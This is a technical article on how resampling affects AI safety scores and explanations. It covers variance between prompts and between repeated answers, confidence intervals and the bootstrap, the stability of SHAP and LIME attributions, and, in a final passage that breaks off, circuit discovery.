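# How stable explanations and safety scores of stochastic AI models are under resampling, and how to state their uncertainty

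## What varies when a model is asked again, and what a confidence interval covers

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and most systems built on one choose each piece of the continuation partly at random. The same question, asked twice, can therefore get two different answers, two different reasons for the answer and, in a safety test, one pass and one fail. Companies, academics and government institutes nonetheless publish single figures and single explanations, such as that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests or that one phrase in the prompt caused a refusal. *Resampling* means repeating such a measurement with a fresh random draw of answers, prompts, data or seeds to see how much the result changes. Most of the statistics involved is old, but deciding which kind of repetition a margin of error should describe takes care, because the measurement can be repeated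 in several ways and they can give very different margins.

### How a model draws an answer

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For the next position in a text, the model computes a score $u_l$ for each token $l$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k/t)}$$

The system draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next position. The number $t$ is the *temperature*. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely tokens. At zero, the system does not use the formula and always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

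In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), the candidates to follow "the quick brown" are "fox", "dog" and "cube", with probabilities of 0.499, 0.287 and 0.213 after the system discards less likely words. Halving the temperature for these three words would raise the probability of "fox" to 0.66 and lower that of "cube" to 0.12. Doubling it would change the probability of "fox" to 0.41 and that of "cube" to 0.27.

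A setting called *top-p* controls the discarding step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescaling those probabilities to sum to one, and drawing from that set. In its experiments with OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, searching for the most probable text produced endless repetition. Drawing from the full distribution produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together held too much of the probability. Temperature and top-p both change the distribution of answers, so a failure rate measured at temperature 1 is a different quantity from one measured at 0.2. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the way developers usually choose these values as ad hoc experimentation.

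Small uncertainties at each position add up over a whole answer. If the most likely token has a 99% chance of being chosen at each step, a 100-token answer will contain only most likely tokens about 37% of the time. A single different token changes the text that all later tokens depend on.

A computer generates random draws from a starting number, the *seed*, so reusing the seed should in principle reproduce the same answer. Outside evaluators can rely on this less and less. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists the seed setting as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for customers who access models through its service, states that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature and top-p settings.

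Switching off the randomness would not remove the problem. Greedy decoding returns a single output even when the model spreads its probability across many, so it hides the variation users would see at ordinary settings (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). A model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt 40% of the time at its normal temperature may give a harmless one in every greedy run.

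Each prompt is better described by a *failure probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 10%, ten independently sampled answers will contain no failures about 35% of the time.

### What researchers measure

A *behaviour score* is the share of sampled answers that show some behaviour, such as complying with a request for malware. Reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so a *judge*, either a fixed rule or a second language model, labels each one as harmful or harmless.

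Explanations come in several forms. A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it contributed to the output. A *circuit* is a small part of a network's internal connections that researchers think performs a given task. A *rationale* is the reason the model writes for its answer, either before the answer (a "chain of thought") or after it. Any of these explanations is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output.

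Explanations and safety scores can vary by chance for different reasons. Many attribution methods delete or blur randomly chosen parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Circuit searches run on a sample of example prompts, and a rationale is itself sampled text. A language model used as a judge may label the same answer differently when run again.

### Three sources of variation

If an evaluator collects new answers to the same prompts with the same settings, the score changes a little because each answer is a new draw. This is *within-prompt* variation, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. Averaging over more answers per prompt shrinks it toward zero.

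If the evaluator instead writes a new set of prompts of the same kind, the score can change because some prompts are much more likely to trigger a failure than others, and the new set will hold a slightly different mix. Wang calls this *between-prompt* variation data noise. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Rerunning them gives the same two scores every time. But if a model has an even chance of being right on a randomly chosen question, the number right out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better. Wang describes data noise as irreducible in the sense that repeated answers to the same questions don't reduce it, though using more questions reduces its effect on the average.

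Results also vary with the *choice of method or setting*, such as the judge, the attribution method or the temperature. Repeating the measurement does not reveal the effect of such a choice, because every repetition uses the same one. Messing's framework treats test items, prompt wordings and repeated calls as random, so their contributions shrink as their numbers grow, and treats temperature, model and scoring method as fixed. The effect of a fixed choice shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several choices; otherwise, Messing recommends reporting the result under each alternative next to the main estimate. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, likewise treats differences between models as systematic rather than as noise. It also warns that drift caused by a provider's changes to a model looks like noise in a snapshot, so the auditor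 has to test for it.

Prompt wording can be either fixed or sampled. An evaluator who uses one template for every test item can't tell how it affected the score, however many items there are. Drawing twenty templates instead gives the evaluator a sample to average over. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to wording, splits the variance of scores into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variability. Averaging over wordings only makes sense if they all have the same meaning, and Messing requires the variants to keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant.

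### Splitting the variance of a failure rate

For a yes-or-no failure the arithmetic is short. Let $p_i$ be the failure probability of prompt $i$, and let $Y$ be 1 if a sampled answer fails and 0 if it does not. Draw a prompt at random from some population of prompts, then draw one answer to it. The *law of total variance* gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

The first term is the between-prompt variance, and the second is the average within-prompt variance. A single yes-or-no draw from a prompt with failure rate $p_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest at 50% and zero if the prompt always or never fails. If $\bar p$ is the mean failure rate, the first term equals $\mathrm{E}[p_i^2]-\bar p^2$ and the second equals $\bar p-\mathrm{E}[p_i^2]$, so they sum to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. A mean failure rate of 10% therefore always gives a total variance of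 0.09, but it doesn't determine how that variance divides between the two terms.

That division determines what extra answers are worth. With $N$ independently drawn prompts and $M$ answers to each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{NM}$$

which is the form that *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives for any average over prompts and answers to them. The number of answers, $M$, appears only under the second term. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates that is due to random sampling.

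Suppose a model answers 100 prompts 10 times each and has a mean failure rate of 10%. If it fails on every prompt 10% of the time, the between-prompt variance is zero and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/1000}$, or 0.95 percentage points. If it always fails on ten of the prompts and never on the rest, the within-prompt variance is zero and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/100}$, or 3 points. In the second case, all ten answers to a prompt have the same result, so nine of them add no information. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for other designs.

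| Design | Every prompt fails 10% of the time | One in ten always fails: wider population | One in ten always fails: these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 answer each | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 100 prompts, 100 answers each | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are correct. If the claim is only about these 100 prompts, and ten always fail while the other 90 always pass, every rerun yields exactly 10%, so there is no uncertainty. If the claim is about the population the prompts came from, there is uncertainty, because another 100 prompts could easily include seven that always fail, or thirteen. The two claims have different *target quantities*, the exact numbers they are about. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction between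 "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

Wang accepts the fixed-set target only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to know those questions. A safety team that reruns a list of known attacks after each software update is arguably another such case. A company that tells the public how often its model misbehaves needs the wider target. It also needs prompts that resemble a draw from the population it names, and no formula can supply those. Messing's example is a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech, so its estimates would be precise but incomplete.

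### Confidence intervals, coverage and the bootstrap

A *95% confidence interval* usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Wang considers this approximation safe for more than about 100 questions. For an estimate of 10%, the 0.95-point standard error gives an interval from 8.1% to 11.9%, and the 3-point standard error gives one from 4.1% to 15.9%.

*Coverage* is how often intervals built by a given method contain the target quantity. It describes the method, because any single interval either contains the target or doesn't. Suppose an analyst treats the thousand answers from the model for which one prompt in ten always fails as independent observations, and so reports a margin of about 1.9 points. Over many fresh sets of 100 prompts, intervals built this way contain the population's true 10% a little less than half the time.

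The choice of method can also lower coverage, and collecting more data then lowers it further. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Three language-model judges scored every match under five prompt wordings, and the target was the average over all fifteen combinations. Conventional 95% intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, coverage fell to 78% because the intervals had narrowed around the average for that one combination, which differed slightly from the target. Messing's corrected intervals kept coverage at or above 95%. Messing notes that they are wider than this target requires because they also allow for judges and wordings outside the panel.

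The *bootstrap* uses computation instead of formulas. The analyst redraws the observed data with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this a few thousand times and looks at the spread. The interval's target depends on what the analyst redraws. For the model with ten always-failing prompts in the set, redrawing answers within each prompt gives a spread of zero, which is right for the fixed set. Redrawing whole prompts, each with all ten of its answers, gives about 3 points, which is right for the wider population. Pooling all thousand answers and redrawing from the pool gives about 0.95 points, which is wrong for both.

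Ten answers to one prompt form a *cluster*, a group of observations that resemble each other, and so do ten rewordings of one template. To generalize to new prompts, an analyst has to resample whole clusters, because the observations in a cluster contain less information than the same number of independent observations.

### Measures of stability, and why stable is not faithful

A failure rate is a single number with a standard error, but explanations are lists, rankings or sets of connections, so researchers use other measures to compare them. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either. Two lists of the five most important words that have three words in common score 3/7, or 0.43, which is lower than "three out of five" suggests. Some overlap is due to chance, since two random lists of five words from a 20-word prompt share 1.25 words on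 average. *Rank correlation* compares the order of all the scores. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With hundreds of features, it can stay high even when the few at the top, which are the ones people read, change rank.

For verdicts, the usual measure is the *share that flip* between two runs. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, two independent answers to it disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the expected share of flips is twice the average within-prompt variance. This share is 18% when every prompt fails 10% of the time, and zero when one prompt in ten always fails and the rest never do. Both models have the same overall failure rate, but the second model's rate for the wider population of prompts is less certain, so few flips are not evidence of a precise failure rate.

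The word "stability" has two meanings. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures it by running one explanation method ten times on the same input and averaging the correlation between the results. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) uses it to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations.

On either meaning, perfect stability is easy to achieve. A method that returns the same list of words for every input and every model never varies, and it carries no information about any of them. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the point about a common stability score, which such a method would max out however wrong its explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put it mathematically. They define *sensitivity* as the largest change in an explanation under a small change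 of input, and the explanation that minimises it is a constant. Their measure of faithfulness, *infidelity*, needs the model. Change the input $x$ by an amount $I$, compare the change in output that the attribution scores $\Phi$ predict with the change that the model $f$ actually shows, and average the squared gap over many changes:

$$\mathrm{E}_I\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\right)^2\right]$$

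A constant list has no way of keeping this small across different inputs and models.

Methods in real use can come close to the constant list. A check by Adebayo and colleagues replaces a network's trained weights with random values and tests whether the attributions change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to VGG16, an image classifier, by randomising the last three layers. For the attribution method SplitLRP, the rank correlation between the scores before and after was about 1.00, so the scores hardly depended on what those layers had learned. The check has critics, and passing it proves little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient.

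Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which standard software found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports an experiment on BERT, a language network, with random weights and no training. When the network processed 300 film-review sentences, some of its internal activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those activations did better than trivially. Part of this result is error from testing many correlations at once, which a standard correction removes. The paper separates such estimation error, which resampling can expose, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well and cases where the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. Resampling may not expose either of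 those problems.

Whether an unstable explanation must be unfaithful is less settled. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* calls stability a prerequisite for faithfulness. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* objects that explanations may differ between neighbouring inputs because the model treats those inputs differently. This objection is sound for neighbouring inputs, but it does not justify a method that returns conflicting attributions for the same model, input and output. Those attributions describe a single computation, so they cannot all be right, though averaging more of the method's random draws may make them agree. Two sampled answers, however, come from separate runs of the model, so their written rationales could differ and both be faithful, each to its own run.

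## Feature attributions: random draws, retrained models and correlated inputs

LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, score input features using only a model's outputs for many altered inputs. Testing every possible alteration would usually take too long, so both methods test a random sample. A new random seed therefore gives somewhat different scores for the same model and input.

### How LIME and SHAP compute a score

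LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Suppose a bank's model $f$ gives loan applicant $x$ a probability of default. LIME generates a few thousand altered applicants $z_1, \dots, z_n$, runs $f$ on each, and gives each a weight $w_i$ that falls with its distance from $x$. It then finds the intercept $\beta_0$ and coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

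$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big(f(z_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$. The seed determines which altered applicants LIME generates.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. For $d$ features, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write the value of feature $i$ as

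$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others take values from rows of a background dataset. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

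For example, a model might use two features, income and debt, to score an applicant. Its average prediction is 0.30 when neither is known, 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.80 with both. If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and debt then adds 0.30. If debt comes first, it adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt. They sum to 0.50, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

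Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so KernelSHAP, which works on any model, samples subsets and fits a weighted regression to the results. Permutation versions sample orderings of the features instead. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the values exactly, without random draws.

In the example, one random order gives income a score of 0.20 or 0.40 with equal probability, so the score's standard deviation is 0.10. The average of $m$ independent orders has a variance of $0.01/m$, so its standard deviation is $0.10/\sqrt{m}$. Averaging 100 orders reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 400. The coefficients in LIME and KernelSHAP are weighted sums of sampled outputs and follow approximately the same rule when the sample is large.

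SHAP's background rows are a separate source of noise. If an analyst picks 100 rows at random and then samples more and more feature orders, the scores converge on the Shapley values for those 100 rows. Only using more rows reduces the difference between those values and the values for the full dataset.

### When two features swap places

Whether this noise matters depends on how close the scores are. Suppose feature A's true score exceeds feature B's by 0.02, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.02 from run to run. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{2}$, or 0.028. A run puts B above A when that difference falls below zero, which has probability

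$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.028}\right) = \Phi(-0.71) \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging ten runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$, and the probability drops to $\Phi(-2.24)$, about 1.3%. Two single runs disagree with each other more often than either is wrong, in $2 \times 0.24 \times 0.76$ or 36% of cases.

SHAP scores for one input have a fixed sum, so overestimating one feature means underestimating others. In the income and debt example, which has only two features, the errors are equal and opposite, and the chance of a swap is then 31% for single runs and 5.7% for averages of ten. The effect shrinks as the number of features grows. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a fixed sum over $m$ equally noisy features multiplies the variance of the difference between two scores by $m/(m-1)$.

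They also give the number of runs needed to keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, which is $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in one run. With independent errors, the example needs six runs. A gap of 0.002 with the same noise would need 542, so establishing the exact order of features with nearly equal scores is rarely worthwhile.

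### Repeating the explanation of one model

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured how much explanations vary between repeated runs on a random forest that predicts whether an American adult earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed and ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times on its prediction for each of 120 people. The median rank correlation between two runs, over 12 features, was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. With either method, two runs typically agreed on the top three features. The comparison somewhat favors KernelSHAP, which used about 60,000 model evaluations per explanation (1,500 feature subsets, each averaged over 40 background rows), while LIME used 5,000.

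Hwang and colleagues found much less agreement in some settings. They ran KernelSHAP five times per input, redrawing 100 background rows each time. For a neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the feature with the highest average score ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

The contrast with Patel is probably due in part to what each study redrew, since Patel attributes KernelSHAP's noise to the choice of subsets. The spacing of the scores also matters. On the credit data, the scores differed little between two runs even when the ranking changed, which Hwang and colleagues take as a sign that many scores lie close together.

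A background that makes repeated runs agree more closely can also move the attributions further from those of the full background. When Hwang and colleagues replaced random rows with the centres of clusters in the data, repeated runs agreed much better. They then compared each run's top three features with those from the full background. For a decision tree on the credit data, the mismatch exceeded a reference level based on mildly shuffled rankings in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with random rows. The cluster centres define a different $v(S)$ and therefore a different target quantity, so more repeats will not remove the mismatch.

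Preprocessing can have a similar effect. Patel grouped ages into three bins of equal width before passing them to the frozen forest. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, but KernelSHAP's score for age moved by a median of 59 times its repeat-to-repeat noise.

### Retraining the model

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, reports a variance of 0.007 between repeated KernelSHAP runs on one model and 0.145 between models. The paper does not specify which quantity has these variances, but if both figures refer to the same score, they combine as prompts and answers do. For $M$ models with $R$ explainer runs each, the variance of the average is

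$$\frac{0.145}{M} + \frac{0.007}{MR}$$

Ten runs on one model give a standard deviation of 0.38, while one run on each of ten models gives 0.12 for the same number of explanations.

The figure of 0.145 may overstate the effect of retraining alone, because the study compared different types of model. It used four types of tree-based model and a logistic regression, trained on 24 datasets, and examined inputs on which all five made the same prediction. The mean rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The type of model is a choice of method, so we can infer little about other types from an average over these five.

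To separate the two effects, Thackshanaramana compared models trained with different seeds using XGBoost, a popular tree-based method. The correlation was 1.000, but the experiment almost certainly compared a model with copies of itself. The models used XGBoost's default settings, which sample neither rows nor columns, and Caraker and colleagues found that 50 seeds produce identical rankings without such sampling. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that "training variance explains nothing". In the same paper, pairs of neural networks had a mean correlation of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 for pairs of different model types.

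Caraker and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on a dataset with 30 measurements of each breast tumour. They call a pair of features unstable if its less common order of importance appears in more than 10% of runs. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, with new background rows each time, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable. When they trained 20 networks, 87% were unstable. Some of the instability across networks comes from the data, because each network had its own split into training and test patients. In a parallel experiment with XGBoost, fixing the split reduced the unstable share from 37% to 23%.

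However, retraining isn't always the larger source of disagreement. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement on datasets of 392 and 988 rows, while changing the explainer's seed caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. A likely reason is that models trained on more data resemble each other more, whereas a background sample of 100 rows is equally noisy regardless of dataset size. The result for the tumour dataset, which has 569 rows, fits this pattern.

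Whether an attribution's uncertainty interval should include retraining noise depends on the claim. If a bank tells a rejected applicant why its model turned them down, other models it might have trained played no part in the decision, so the interval needs to include only the explainer's noise, which more draws can remove. If the bank claims that debt predicts default better than income does, or that next month's retrained model will rely on the same features, the interval must also include retraining noise.

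Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on the same simulated lending task and found that, for 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection depended on the model. This is a serious problem for anyone who presents the reason as a general fact about lending, but it does not show that any one model's explanation was wrong.

### Why one ranking cannot match every model

Caraker and colleagues formalize this disagreement as a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is higher. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training could produce, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. According to the theorem, no ranking has all three properties if the models have the *Rashomon property*, meaning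 that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $j$ higher and another that scores $k$ higher.

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$, and a stable ranking must then put $j$ first for every model. But some model gives $k$ the higher score, and a ranking faithful to that model must put $k$ first.

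The proof is correct, and the paper checks it in the proof language Lean, but the premise contains nearly all of the conclusion. If two models order a pair of features differently, no single ranking can match both. Completeness isn't needed under the definition as written, because a ranking faithful to both models would have to place each feature above the other. A tie would violate the definition too. The paper's advice from the theorem, to choose two of the three properties, works only with a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking must never contradict a model's scores but may contain ties.

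It therefore matters how often the premise holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold for features with interchangeable roles in the data. If the training procedure treats all features alike, swapping the names of two such features gives an equally likely model that ranks them in the opposite order, so each order appears half the time. The argument also requires exact ties between scores to have zero probability, and Caraker and colleagues describe their proof of that step as informal.

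Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone is not enough to make their importance ranking unstable. Two of the tumour measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of cases across 50 XGBoost models. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the prediction. None of the correlated pairs in that dataset was unstable.

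Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable correlated pair in 52 of the datasets (68%). A dataset with many features can easily have one such pair. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

### What a tie gives up

For a group of correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting a tie where the average gives no clear order. This discards the order within the group, which for five interchangeable features is $\log_2 5!$, or 6.9 bits, of information. They argue that this information was random anyway, which is true across the whole population of models. But a single deployed model may rely heavily on perimeter and hardly at all on area. An engineer needs to know this if the perimeter readings become unreliable,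 and can't learn it from a reported tie. For such uses, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the single model's scores, with a warning, alongside the averaged ranking.

Deciding when to report a tie is also difficult, because averages are almost never exactly equal. The paper's test divides the mean difference between two features by its standard error and treats the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96. With five models, a result below 1.96 may only mean that there are too few models to detect a difference.

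Perimeter had a higher average score than area over all 50 models, 0.940 against 0.901, but the order flipped in 30% of trials that averaged 25 models. It never flipped in trials that averaged 50, probably because there were only 50 models and an average of all of them cannot vary. The gap between the two scores is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the swap formula predicts a wrong order in about 14% of averages of 50 models. Getting that rate below 5% would require averaging about 120 models.

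### What each interval covers

Averaging over retrained models reduces the instability that retraining causes. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues cut the flip rate from 18.7% for single models to 3.7% for averages of 25. When they instead bootstrapped the SHAP values of a single model, the flip rate was 18.8%, because bootstrapping them never produces a different model.

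Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study the explainer's noise alone. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. The *separability* of two features is 0 if their distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with a gap of $\Delta$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals

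$$\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

An explanation is *k-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from each other by at least a chosen threshold. With a random forest on one dataset, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for 96% of inputs.

Separability describes single runs. In the earlier example, where the gap equals one standard deviation, it is 0.55. Adding runs makes the estimate of that number more precise but doesn't raise the number itself. An analyst who reports averages of ten runs should calculate separability for those averages, which gives 0.94. High separability also doesn't mean that the gap is large. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores hardly varied, so neighbouring features reached a separability of 1 however small the difference between them.

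Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, include the training data. They draw a bootstrap sample of the data, refit the model, compute SHAP values for the observations left out, and repeat this up to 1,000 times. Each feature then gets the score

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the feature's total attribution is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the totals. A feature scores well if models use it often, heavily and consistently.

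The test of the score used 600 simulated observations with 1,000 features, ten of which were informative. With 1,000 refits, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12. With only ten refits, the top of the ranking was just as accurate, but the lowest-ranked informative feature fell from 85th to 317th. A single SHAP run gave the most informative feature a score of zero.

RoSHAP is a ranking score, but an analyst can take an interval from the distribution of attributions behind it. More refits give a more accurate estimate of the interval's width but do not narrow it, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 600 observations. To save computation, Xiang and colleagues approximate the distribution as normal, using a theorem that assumes attributions for different observations are independent. But attributions from the same refit share a model, and if that model does not use a feature, the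 feature's attributions are zero for every observation. The theorem's formula therefore probably underestimates the variance. The spread measured across refits does not depend on that formula.

None of these procedures varies the settings that the analyst chose. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps coefficients small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy, but their top-ranked genes differed. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation.

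Bensmail then simulated researchers who each try a range of regularisation strengths, average the attributions and publish the top 50 genes. Across 350 simulated researchers, the middle of the range largely determined which single model the published list most resembled (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists from a conventional range. An interval computed from such an average would describe the range the researcher happened to pick.

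Averaging can also produce an explanation that matches none of the models being averaged. Bensmail reconstructed a published workflow and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list. Such a list may still estimate average importance well, but it can't explain how any one of those models reaches its predictions.

| Procedure | Variation in the interval | Variation left out |
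|---|---|---|
| Repeated explainer runs on one model (Conti and colleagues) | The explainer's random draws | Retraining, new data, settings, type of model |
| Average over retrained models (Caraker and colleagues) | Training seeds, and data splits if they change | Settings, type of model |
| Bootstrap with refitting (Xiang and colleagues) | Training data, and any seeds that change between refits | Settings, type of model |
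| Average over a range of settings (Bensmail) | Settings within the chosen range | Settings outside it, type of model |

### Explaining a model that writes text

The models in these studies return a number for each input, and the attribution divides that number among the input features. A language model instead defines a probability distribution over possible answers, so the analyst first has to decide what $v(S)$ measures.

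One option is to fix a text $y$ that the model has already produced and attribute its log-probability given the prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model computes these probabilities without drawing an answer, so the explainer's draws are the main source of noise. This option is suited to investigating why the model gave one particular answer.

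The alternative is to attribute the probability of a behaviour, such as refusing, over all the answers the model might give. A claim about what makes a model refuse needs this kind of attribution, because attributing the probability of a single answer can give a completely different result. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time, using two wordings equally often. Deleting the word "please" from the request changes the probabilities of the two wordings from 30% each to 10% and 50%. An attribution of the first wording would give "please" a large score, since deleting it cuts that wording's probability by two thirds. An attribution of refusal based on this deletion would give it a score of zero, because the total probability of refusing is still 60%.

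The second kind also takes much more computation, because the analyst has to estimate every $v(S)$ from sampled answers. When the chance of refusal is near 50%, the difference in refusal between one answer with a phrase and one without it has a variance of about 0.5. Reducing the standard deviation of the phrase's score to 0.01 takes about 5,000 such pairs. To score 20 phrases together, an analyst can add them one at a time in a random order, which takes 21 answers per order, or about 105,000 for 5,000 orders. The scores hold only for the temperature and top-p used to sample the answers.

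Caraker and colleagues ran a small test on DistilBERT, a language network. They trained it five times with different seeds to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then ranked the words in ten test sentences by how much attention the network gave them. The order of neighbouring words was unstable in 14.5% of pairs. With only five versions, a pair exceeds the 10% threshold if just one version orders it differently. The test also used attention weights rather than Shapley values, and they call the result suggestive. Once trained, DistilBERT always gives the same classification for the same sentence, so the 14.5% includes none of the variation between answers that a chatbot would add.

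## Circuits inside the network: how much they change with the data and the method

Circuit discovery scores the connections inside a network much as an attribution method scores the words of a prompt. It then keeps only the highest-scoring connections. Researchers often publish these connections without any measure of uncertainty, so a reader can't tell which of them barely scored high enough to be kept.

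### How a circuit search works

A standard test case is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Sara". Researchers pair this *clean* prompt with a *corrupted* one, in which an unrelated name such as "Paul" replaces the second "Lisa", so that nothing in the prompt favours Sara over Lisa. A metric $M$, for example the model's score for "Sara" minus its score for "Lisa", measures the preference. Researchers then try to explain the change in $M$ between the two prompts.

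Language models consist of layers of components that take the outputs of earlier components as input. Researchers draw this as a graph with a connection from each component to every later one that can use its output. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has about 30,000 such connections.

To test one connection, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces that connection's signal with the one recorded from the corrupted prompt. This is called *patching*. If $M$ drops sharply, the connection matters.

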